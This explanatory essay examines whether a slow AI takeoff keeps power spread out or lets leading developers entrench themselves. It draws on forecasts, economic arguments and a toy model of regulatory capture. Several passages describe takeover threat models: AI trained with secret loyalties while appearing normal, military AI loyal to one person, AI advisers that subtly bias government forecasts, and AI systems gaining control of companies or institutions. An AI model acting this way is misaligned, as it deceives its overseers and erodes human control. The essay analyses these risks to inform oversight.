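# Gradual entrenchment of leading AI developers under slow takeoff

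## What are slow takeoff, checks and entrenchment?

AI takeoff is the period during which artificial intelligence goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about how long it will last, partly because its length affects who will hold power at the end. If takeoff lasted a week, others might not have time to oppose whoever started it. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the world through years of continuous growth. Many people think this looks safer, since rival companies could catch up and courts, legislatures and voters could react. Others worry that the same years would let the leading developers win over their regulators and make customers and the public dependent on them, without a crisis that would prompt anyone to object.

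People on both sides often mean different things by "slow", and some equate a slow takeoff with a widely shared one.

### Christiano's test

Definitions of takeoff differ over where it starts and ends. Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure it from the first AI of nearly human ability to AI that far exceeds people in almost every area. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures it from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Both definitions require judging what AI systems could do, and experts often disagree about that.

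In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff that needs only economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and a somewhat worse version of transformative AI would already speed up the economy greatly. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to this pattern.

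A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would still be fast by everyday standards. World output would double in four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2). The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised government estimate that Axios reported in November. That was a strong quarter, and at that pace an economy takes between 16 and 17 years to double.

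A four-year doubling requires growth to average 19% a year, but the growth can be uneven. Three years at 3% followed by one year at 83% would satisfy the four-year condition, though few people would call that gradual. Christiano's full statement addresses this by also requiring an eight-year doubling (about 9% a year) before the first two-year doubling (about 41% a year), and so on up the scale. Growth therefore has to pass through the intermediate rates and spend some time at each.

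AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) examines estimates of world output reaching far back into prehistory, looking for any doubling that came without an earlier doubling in at most four times the span. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a likely one in the preceding six thousand years, around the start of farming. Every later acceleration followed a slower doubling of that kind. This gives some support for expecting a slow takeoff, though not a lot, because the ancient figures are sparse and history contains very few great accelerations. The two obvious ones are farming and industry, and farming seems to have lacked the slower doubling.

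World output is also a late signal. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains that AI could improve steadily for years while the part of the economy it drives stays small. That part could then dominate total output almost at once, so the growth figures would show a fast takeoff even though the technology had developed slowly. The lag matters even more for questions about power, because a contest for control can be largely over before the economic data move. European states ruled much of the Americas by 1700, well over a century before world growth visibly picked up.

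### Slower than a jump, or slow enough for institutions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used an older scale on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would count as moderate on this scale, so two people with identical forecasts can disagree about whether to call the takeoff slow.

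Some writers use "slow takeoff" to mean only that AI will not leap overnight. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects that "slow" has come to mean "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date, because useful AI starts feeding resources into better AI earlier. Davidson dislikes the word too. His model gives about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs, by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with clearly superhuman AI within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but steep.

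The other meaning is that takeoff will leave enough time for elections, lawsuits and legislation to run their course. That is a much stronger claim, and the comforting argument depends on it. Americans elect a president every four years. The US Justice Department sued Google over its dominance in search in October 2020; the court ruled that Google had broken the law in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties due to start later. If takeoff lasted Davidson's four years, a lawsuit that began when AI could do a fifth of all jobs and moved at the pace of the Google case would reach its first ruling at about the time AI overtook everyone, with the remedy still to come. A takeoff can thus be slow compared with an overnight jump and still be too fast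 for the institutions that people are counting on. Fast takeoff usually means a path from modest to overwhelming capability within months or less, which leaves those institutions no time to act.

### Speed and distribution

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed setting speed aside and asking instead where a takeoff falls between concentrated (inside one organization in one country) and distributed (across many organizations and countries). CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats speed and the concentration of power as separate properties and notes the usual expectation that a slow takeoff gives more actors time to catch up. That expectation needs its own argument, because the definitions allow twenty years of steady progress inside a single state programme, or a very quick takeoff in which a dozen companies copy one another's advances within weeks.

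*Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, which quotes Ngo's proposal, distinguishes concentration of development (who builds the best models), services (who runs them for customers) and control (who decides what the models do). On this account, a few firms now dominate development and are consolidating services, while control remains diffuse because vast numbers of users choose the models' tasks.

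A commenter on that post objected that the three form a chain, because whoever owns the models and the machines can cut everyone else off at any time. A reply pointed to Amazon's cloud business. Amazon could seize the servers it rents out, but it depends on the rental income and is bound by contracts and law. The same exchange included the concession that a government could nationalize AI, which would show that it had held control all along. If the objector is right, users control AI only at the supplier's discretion, for as long as it needs their money. If Amazon is the right comparison, users keep control as long as they can leave and courts enforce contracts, so it is important to watch whether those outside limits hold.

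### The distributed checks

Distributed checks are limits on AI developers that come from many independent sources. When these checks work, they produce pluralism, in which several independent actors hold real power and can limit one another. Each check has its own tools and weak point.

| Check | What it can do to a developer | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Win away customers and staff; release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | Chips, capital and skilled people |
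| Customers | Cancel, move to another supplier, insist on contract terms | A real alternative and a low switching cost (the money, time or quality lost by changing supplier) |
| Courts | Award damages, forbid a practice, break up a company | A law that fits the case, a plaintiff who can afford it, and time |
| Regulators | Demand information, impose fines, block mergers or products | Legal powers, expert staff, independence from the industry |
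| States | Pass and enforce their own laws when the national government does nothing | Freedom from federal preemption, in which US federal law overrides state law on the same matter |
| Voters | Replace the officials who write and enforce the rules | Awareness of the issue, and candidates who differ on it |
| Employees | Refuse work, resign, warn outsiders | Scarce skills and protection from retaliation |
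| Press | Expose what a company would rather hide | Sources, and income that does not depend on the company |

Only courts, regulators and states can compel a developer to do anything. Rivals and customers can cost it money. Employees can sometimes do more than their formal position suggests. After thousands of Google employees protested in 2018, the company chose not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The press and voters work mostly through others, so a newspaper investigation achieves little if the regulator lacks the staff to act on it. Counting checks can therefore mislead, because eight that all depend on a competent regulator are closer to one.

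Checks on power do not always make AI safer, either. CeSIA's chapter points out that competition among developers can push them to deploy quickly and cut corners.

### Entrenchment and the incumbents

A developer is entrenched when its lead has become hard to remove because the means of removing it have weakened. A large market share alone doesn't make a developer entrenched. Suppose a state tax agency buys AI from one company because its model makes the fewest errors. Two years later a rival's model is better, and the agency switches within a month. The first company was not entrenched, because it lost the agency's business once its product was no longer the best.

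Now suppose the agency has let go the staff who could process returns by hand, its records are in the company's own format, and the officials who write its purchasing rules used to work for the company. The agency knows the rival's model is better and cheaper, but it renews the old contract anyway. In this version the company has entrenched itself. Its market share on the day of the first sale was the same in both stories, so share alone is poor evidence of entrenchment. It is more useful to look at what happens when the leader falls behind or misbehaves.

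A group can entrench itself even while its members compete hard. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) reported that, days after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it on one broad index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another. On that evidence, no single laboratory looks safe in first place, but the scores don't show whether a newcomer could join the leaders or whether a legislature could restrain them all.

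An incumbent is a firm or government that already holds a leading position in AI. In December 2026 the main incumbent firms are the frontier labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta and others behind them), the cloud companies that rent out computing power (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle), and the chip makers. The most important chip makers are Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes them. These categories overlap. Google builds models, runs a cloud and designs its own chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all invested in labs that buy computing power from them. The governments of the United States and China are also incumbents, but they are harder to classify because a government can act as a check on its companies while having its own interest in staying ahead.

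### How slow is it, in fact?

The hopeful and worried arguments both assume a slow takeoff, but in the autumn of 2026 several well-known forecasters moved away from that assumption. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, made the sharpest revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

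Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. From this estimate, Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even their most aggressive earlier model had assigned that value a probability of less than 4% for that month. Their projections from it put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028, depending on the method.

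That puts a lot of weight on one uncertain estimate about one company. The group's view has also changed a lot within a single year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of their scenario's pace, and by July they put it nearer 75%. In November they thought AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. The November estimate uses a different measure, so the reversal is less complete than it sounds, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the next revision as well.

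Christiano has also shifted his view. He told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the labs do not slow down. World output has not come close to doubling in the past four years. If superintelligence arrived within that year and output soon doubled in a single year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's 2018 test, even if the models had improved smoothly. It could still count as slow if factories, permits and habit held the economy back for long enough afterwards.

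Many informed people expect a slower takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on the same podcast (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They disagreed mainly about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research if the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Erdil gives such a runaway loop a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

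Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, a year with no regular federal election in the United States. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and the country will hold three presidential elections between those years.

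## Why is slow takeoff expected to keep power spread out?

People who expect a slow takeoff to preserve pluralism have several independent reasons. Some focus on rival laboratories and some on regulators, while others mainly fear what governments might do in the name of safety. Each argument depends on a premise, often unstated, about rivalry, institutions or the spread of technology.

### Rivals stay close behind the leader

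In an older picture of takeoff, associated with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one project builds one AI that improves itself until nobody can oppose it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, described the reply he kept hearing. According to this reply, sudden technological jumps are very rare, and a project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined to pull far ahead. Growth should look more like the Industrial Revolution, with many projects advancing together and trading or stealing each other's technology. The front-runner would always face rivals only slightly weaker than itself, and they could form a coalition against it.

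A self-improving AI could out-innovate everyone if nobody else had anything similar, but in a slow takeoff everyone's research is speeding up at once, and the world as a whole speeds up more than any one project. Christiano also expects an AI slightly worse than the best to provide almost as much military capability, so the runner-up could still defend itself.

Some history supports this expectation. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. Kokotajlo thinks any great power of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other powers had not resisted. But the powers divided most of the world among themselves while keeping one another in check, so the balance between them did little for the people outside it.

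The expectation that slow takeoff will keep power spread out depends on knowledge reaching the followers faster than the leader can add to it. Kokotajlo disputes this, arguing that a leader that hoards its own discoveries while using everyone else's can widen its lead. For now the followers are close. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best downloadable model about three months behind the best public closed ones. A coalition against the leader would also require its rivals to see it as a threat and be free to act on that. This is less obvious when the cloud companies both compete with the labs and invest in them.

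### Small failures come before large ones

If AI improves in small steps, engineers can compare each new system with one they already understand, which gives them a better chance of catching a dangerous fault while it is still minor. Outsiders can also see which projects look reckless and step in. In a fast takeoff, everyone depends on a single team to be careful.

The best-developed account of how institutions would learn is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society, but over decades. They expect companies to cut corners on safety, as steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once did. Companies do this when someone else bears the cost of accidents, and stop once regulators make them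 bear it themselves. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden stock market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and now leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Federal, state and local regulators oversaw the industry, and the threat of losing a licence disciplined all of the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause commercial success here, though their evidence covers only four companies, the fourth being Tesla.

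Car crashes are also unusually easy to learn from, because they are sudden and public, and investigators can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault. Even so, it took decades for people to hold manufacturers responsible for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the recommendation algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

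The argument assumes that early failures will be small and traceable, and that institutions will make rules in response before the next generation of systems arrives. On the second assumption, Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, that "we are not great at normal policymaking". They blame decades of accumulating veto points and procedure in the US federal government. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures supported both by people who fear superintelligence and by people who don't, such as transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. State legislatures have been more active, with about 700 AI bills introduced in 2024 and dozens passed.

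That is a large concession, because their whole strategy is resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies and many local bodies to work together. If they can't, they will do very little even with the extra time a longer takeoff gives them.

### Capable tools reach many people early

Christiano writes in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the main disagreement is about the period before very powerful AI exists. He thinks weaker systems "will already have radically transformed the world" by then. On this view, companies, armies and citizens would already have strong AI of their own when the first superhuman AI arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces this gradualist view to the economist Robin Hanson, and notes that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

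Narayanan and Kapoor also expect wide use of AI before any decisive moment, but they expect use to spread slowly. They treat inventing AI methods, building products, people adopting those products, and organizations restructuring around them as separate steps. Electric power did not clearly raise productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures predate the agents of 2026, so they are better evidence of habits than of current use.

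*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that slow adoption leaves room for intervention. It describes a long causal chain between a more capable model and its effect on society, with people and institutions able to act at many points along it. It argues that this would hold even if AI began improving itself, since many limits on what AI can do lie outside the technology.

Institutions get the most time to adapt if AI spreads slowly, but a balance of power among ordinary people requires it to spread quickly, before the strongest systems appear. Both goals could be met if people get access early and institutions come to rely deeply on AI later. Anyone can open a chatbot today, while a hospital may take years to reorganize around one. But a supplier can cut off access to its servers, so a more secure balance of power requires people to have models they can run themselves.

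Individuals may catch up too slowly. The programmer Vitalik Buterin estimates in *d/acc* (2025) that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. If takeoff lasts about four years, as in Davidson's model, a laptop at the end could run only what a supercomputer ran a year before takeoff began. Well-funded companies and states, which own data centres, would be only months behind the leader. The likely result is that a few dozen organizations share power and everyone else is their customer.

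The argument also assumes that people using AI remain in charge of it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially those working in teams with simple tools. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from a lead of 20 points in spring 2025. A tie doesn't refute the prediction, but the trend is against it. If AI working alone comes to beat people who use AI, owning a good tool will protect people less.

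The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and that there are strict speed limits on its progress. This objection is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the argument than for Christiano's, which depends on weaker systems changing the world early.

### Centralizing AI could create the tyranny it was meant to prevent

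Some people who fear misuse or loss of control want only a few closely watched organizations to have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, after the policy for nuclear weapons, and they think it would increase the risks. Licensing requirements for developers and bans on open-weight models reduce competition. If thousands of products run on the same model, attackers who find one flaw can exploit it in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety work requires.

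Enforcement would also have to keep tightening. Nuclear controls are expensive, but they work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The methods for building AI are widely known, and the cost of any given capability keeps falling. A government determined to keep AI scarce would therefore move from licensing models to restricting what researchers publish, and perhaps where they travel. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that the state would keep these powers and use them on later technologies.

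Their test case is the US government's attempt to control encryption. The government restricted exports, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and the executive eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to rely on the technology. The precedent is evidence of government overreach, but also of distributed checks pushing the government back.

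Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reaches a similar conclusion from the balance between attack and defence. He first made the case in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argues that decentralized politics does best when defence is easy, and that when attack is easy, people end up in a war of all against all or under a permanent protector. He wants people to speed up protective technologies, such as air filtering, vaccines and secure software, without handing more power to a central authority. He calls this programme "d/acc", where the "d" stands for "decentralized", "democratic" and "defensive", and "acc" for "acceleration".

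He therefore argues that simply giving everyone powerful AI does not solve the problem of a world that favours attackers. He also criticizes those who would centralize it for overlooking that the central authority can itself be the source of danger, as when the World Health Organization took a long time to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

The objection Buterin found most compelling is that defensive technology might work given half a century, but superintelligence could be a few years away. His answer starts with legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI. If that proved too weak, he would equip industrial AI chips to stop running unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own military. He wants the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99%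 for a year or two.

This proposal is surprising coming from an advocate of decentralization, since any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI. The all-or-nothing design stops them from favouring a friend, but one of them could still use the threat of a shutdown as leverage. Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps.

The expectation that slow takeoff will keep power spread out depends largely on whether AI remains a tool that people can defend against. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that promoting open models would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They also exclude military AI from their 2025 analysis, while Buterin thinks militaries are the actors most likely to cause an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against centralization is therefore stronger for commercial AI than for the actors with the most coercive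 power.

### What the extra time is worth

Together, these arguments make a slow takeoff more likely to go well than a fast one, but not clearly safer. Many small steps, each with a small risk, can add up to as much danger as one leap. Having several independently built AIs makes it more likely that at least one is trustworthy and can help people check the others, but also that at least one is dangerous. Years of harmless use could persuade the public either to demand strict safety rules, as it did for nuclear power, or to dismiss every warning as alarmist. The outcome depends heavily on how competent institutions are during those years.

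Those who expect entrenchment accept much of the pluralist case, including that takeoff may last years, that no single project need dominate, and that rivals may stay close. They reject the claim that courts, regulators and voters will use the time to correct the leaders. The leaders have the same years to act, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how they might make a temporary advantage permanent by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation.

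*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe, but also that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Pluralists can fairly ask anyone who predicts that outcome to show more than that it is possible, and to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

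## How could leading AI developers become entrenched without a crisis?

The entrenchment argument tries to meet the pluralists' challenge without a coup, a runaway AI or even a villain. It starts with a developer that is slightly ahead and ends with one that nobody can restrain, and most of the steps in between are legal and look reasonable at the time. In its general form it has four premises:

1. A modest lead in AI brings a developer money and makes it hard to do without.
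2. Money and indispensability buy influence over rules, markets and information.
3. That influence protects the lead, or at least the position that the lead created.
4. No single step is large enough to set off a response.

If all four are true, a developer can become entrenched while elections, courts and regulators carry on as usual.

Suppose one company's model is four months ahead of everyone else's. Hospitals and ministries sign up for it, and some of the revenue pays for a policy office. When the legislature decides that advanced models need safety testing, the company's engineers help write the standard because they are among the few people who know how to do the testing. The standard is good, but meeting it costs $20 million a year, which the company can easily afford and a start-up cannot. A year later, the company's lead has shrunk to one month, but fewer firms are left to catch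 up.

The argument depends most on the claim that influence protects the lead. If it didn't, a company's influence would fade as rivals caught up and bought influence of their own. The argument also requires that customers find it hard to switch, regulators rely on the industry and the public overlook small changes, and each of these is a separate empirical question. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70% chance and treats them as independent should give all four together only about a 24% chance. But the premises probably aren't independent. In a country where money easily buys rules, those rules will probably protect whoever paid for them, which would make the joint probability higher than 24%.

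### How the argument developed

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, could let companies grow far larger. Size brings savings, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, because managers and staff have their own aims and hide things from one another. If every worker were an AI loyal to the chief executive, most of those costs would vanish. Dai predicted that some countries would go further and put their whole productive economy under one AGI, which would let them outcompete countries that refused. Dai thought many people's pictures of slow takeoff left this out.

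Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was summarizing the post for a newsletter, replied that the argument should make people worry more about governments than about companies. He wrote that existing institutions already stop companies from gaining too much power, and he saw no strong reason for that to change. Dai argued that countries limit the size of companies partly because monopolies make an economy less efficient, and inefficient countries fall behind. If AGI made giant companies efficient, competition between countries would start to work against antitrust law, which might then survive only through inertia. Dai conceded that voters also support such laws because they fear concentrated power, and that this fear would persist. Shah thought this domestic pressure explained most of the limits on companies.

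Another participant doubted that institutions would cope even for a short time, guessing that the US government lags technological change by about ten years. The participant thought that even in a fairly slow takeoff, one or more companies might gain unprecedented power within two or three years, and that by the time the government settled on a response, the government would be irrelevant or much more deeply captured than it already was. Shah found this plausible but said he would bet against it. The ten-year and two-to-three-year figures were both guesses in a comment thread. If the ten-year figure is right, the government could respond in time at its usual pace only if takeoff lasted more than a decade.

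Kokotajlo initially considered a more dramatic route. His 2019 post gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", an edge large enough for the project to take over the world if it chose. He assumed that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. A 30-year lead would probably have been enough for a great power to conquer everyone else in the industrial era, so a lead of four months to three years might be enough at the higher speeds.

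Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If a company has 100 ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival gains 50 a year, the company is two years ahead. If faster research raises the rival's rate to 500 a year, the same 100 ideas put the company only about ten weeks ahead. The leader speeds up too, but if nine-tenths of its new ideas come from public research, the rival benefits equally from those and the lead in time still shrinks sharply. He concluded that this makes total dominance unlikely to the extent that takeoff is distributed.

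That correction supports the pluralist case, but the same review contains much of the entrenchment argument. Kokotajlo wrote that big companies can lengthen their lead by slowing competitors, for example "by lobbying to raise regulatory barriers to entry". He also explained that he had imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism enhanced by technology, perhaps with some foul play, and never by fighting a war against it. Usually he imagined this happening after AIs had taken over the company itself. Even if a technical lead shrinks to weeks, it could be long enough for a company to gain this kind of influence, which it would not automatically lose when a rival's model caught up.

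### Disempowerment without a plan

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give an account that does not depend on an ambitious company. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work, which gives them an incentive to look after people whatever their leaders want. For example, a government that relies on taxes from wages does better when its citizens are healthy, educated and unlikely to rebel.

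If AI does most of the work, companies depend less on people, who then have less power to influence them. Strikes have little effect when a company can replace the strikers, and boycotts hurt less when people without wages have less to spend. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. Students and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes the takeover more likely. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow labour law for human staff, but face few equivalent obligations for AI. As companies grow richer, they can influence policy and public opinion, and favourable policy makes them richer still.

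Kulveit and colleagues also explain why this might not feel like a crisis. In a milder version they call relative disempowerment, AI systems make a growing share of the economy's decisions, while growth stays strong and people keep getting richer through shares, welfare payments or a basic income.

As evidence that the economy currently depends on people, Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of US output for over a century and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. They rely mainly on reasoning about incentives to argue that people would lose political control if AI sharply lowered labour's share. That would not necessarily follow, since retired people earn no wages and politicians in democracies still court them.

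### Three routes, with and without a fast takeoff

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought wrote for the careers charity, covers deliberate and accidental concentration together. It describes three routes, and the danger is greatest when they combine:

- **Power grabs.** Someone uses AI to seize an existing institution. A head of state might deploy military AI that obeys one person and not the law, or a chief executive might train models with "secret loyalties", which serve that executive while appearing to behave normally.
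- **Economic forces.** Some organizations become rich enough to steer governments or ignore them, and governments that draw their revenue from AI companies have less need of their citizens.
- **Epistemic interference.** People lose the ability to see what is happening and to organize against it, because developers work in secret, events move too fast, AI advisers are subtly biased or someone deliberately misleads them.

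Wealth makes it easier to seize power, seizing power brings more wealth and control of information, and a confused public is less able to resist the concentration of wealth or power.

The article includes a fictional scenario in which a US president proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Economic forecasts predict that blocking it would cause collapse and let China overtake the US, so the proposal is quietly dropped. The company that wants the merger also built the AI systems that produced the forecasts. The scenario begins with an intelligence explosion in 2029, a runaway process in which AI rapidly builds better AI, but even without one, biased advice could stop a government from blocking a merger.

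Discussing slower takeoffs on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar said that a company secretly building a robot army would need an intelligence explosion to get far enough ahead. A head of state who wanted personally loyal military AI would not need one, and could buy the AI from several evenly matched suppliers. Hadshar expects many of the economic effects to come late and perhaps gradually. She also thinks epistemic interference may matter more in a slower takeoff, since influence over what people believe takes time to accumulate. In that case, the extra years would give this influence more time to weaken checks on power.

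For the economic route, Hadshar compares AI with oil. Some states that depend on oil revenue are undemocratic, but Norway is a healthy democracy. That may be because its institutions were strong before it found oil, or because oil supplies only about 30% of its government revenue, compared with roughly 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, by her rough figures. The first explanation should reassure established democracies, but the second should worry them if AI companies eventually provide nearly all government revenue, as she expects.

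She expects human institutions to respond in time if change continues at its usual pace, but she doesn't think that pace is plausible, even without an intelligence explosion. Her worry about slow takeoff concerns a middle range, in which AI changes the world much faster than today but no developer gets far ahead of the others. Her argument would be weakest if takeoff lasted decades.

### Firms, governments or AI systems

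These accounts share a mechanism, in which power brings the means to keep power, but they disagree about who ends up with it.

| Account | Who gains power | What protects the position |
|---|---|---|
| Dai | Giant AI-run companies, or a state that runs its economy through one AI | Efficiency that rivals cannot match |
| Kokotajlo's review | A company that wins over the government, probably under the control of its own AIs | Lobbying, activism and barriers to entry |
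| Kulveit and colleagues | AI systems, perhaps without any person or company in charge | Institutions no longer need human work |
| 80,000 Hours | A small group of executives, officials or both | Loyal AI, wealth and a public that cannot see what is happening |

Hadshar treats the distinction between a few people gaining power and AI systems gaining it as a convenience for analysis, since much the same forces could lead to either. The distinction matters more for choosing remedies. Auditing models for secret loyalties could prevent a coup but would do little about an economy that no longer needs workers. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that tighter government supervision of AI companies could prevent a corporate takeover but make a takeover by government officials easier. Requiring companies to disclose more about their models and how they use them would help against most of these outcomes, which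 is one reason people who disagree about the danger often agree on transparency.

### Would a lead really buy protection?

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, though large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage. The lack of lobbying weakens the argument that AI developers would use their money to obtain protective rules. The paper also predicts that a central AI regulator would attract many other interest groups, because AI threatens the income of schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies. An AI company that tried to win over the regulator would face experienced opponents. If one of them captured the regulator, the public might still lose, but the AI developers would not be entrenched.

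However, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists conditions that make regulatory capture more likely, including rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and concentrated resources. All of these are present in AI. Past restraint by software companies may also be a poor guide to how AI companies will behave, since most software companies had few sector-specific rules to shape.

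A broader objection is that almost nobody wants extreme concentration of power. Most rich and powerful people would lose from it too, and they have the means to fight it. Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours several reasons why they might not. War or unemployment could absorb their attention. Early moves would look like ordinary lobbying and collusion, and it could be too late to resist by the time the difference was clear. Shareholders might be growing so rich that they would accept losing political power. These reasons explain how resistance could fail without showing that it would. They are also less persuasive for a coalition of rival billion-dollar companies, whose lawyers would be watching one another full time.

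### A simple model of capture and correction

A small invented model helps separate the two sides' actual disagreements from differences in wording. Its rates are examples, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Let L be the share of oversight that depends on incumbents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Oversight here includes the tests that regulators run, the experts they consult and the money they live on. L changes according to

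dL/dt = kL(1 − L) − mL

The first term stands for capture, and k is the capture rate. Capture speeds up as L grows, because an agency that already tests models with a company's software will find it easiest to write the next rule around that software. It slows when little independent oversight remains to capture. The second term stands for correction, and m is the yearly rate at which institutions undo existing dependence, perhaps by hiring their own experts or changing supplier.

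If k is greater than m, L settles at 1 − m/k, however small it was at first. Otherwise L falls to zero. If k is 0.5 a year, m is 0.2 a year and incumbents start with 5% of oversight, L reaches 30% after about eight years and eventually settles at 60%. Changing the rates gives the following results.

| Change | k | m | L after 8 years | L in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30% | 60% |
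| Halve both rates | 0.25 | 0.1 | 14% | 60% |
| Halve only capture | 0.25 | 0.2 | 7% | 20% |
| Halve only correction | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% | 80% |

If the rates of capture and correction are both halved, L takes sixteen years to reach 30% instead of eight, but it still ends at 60%. So a defender of slow takeoff needs to show that slowness reduces capture more than it reduces correction, not just that events will move more slowly.

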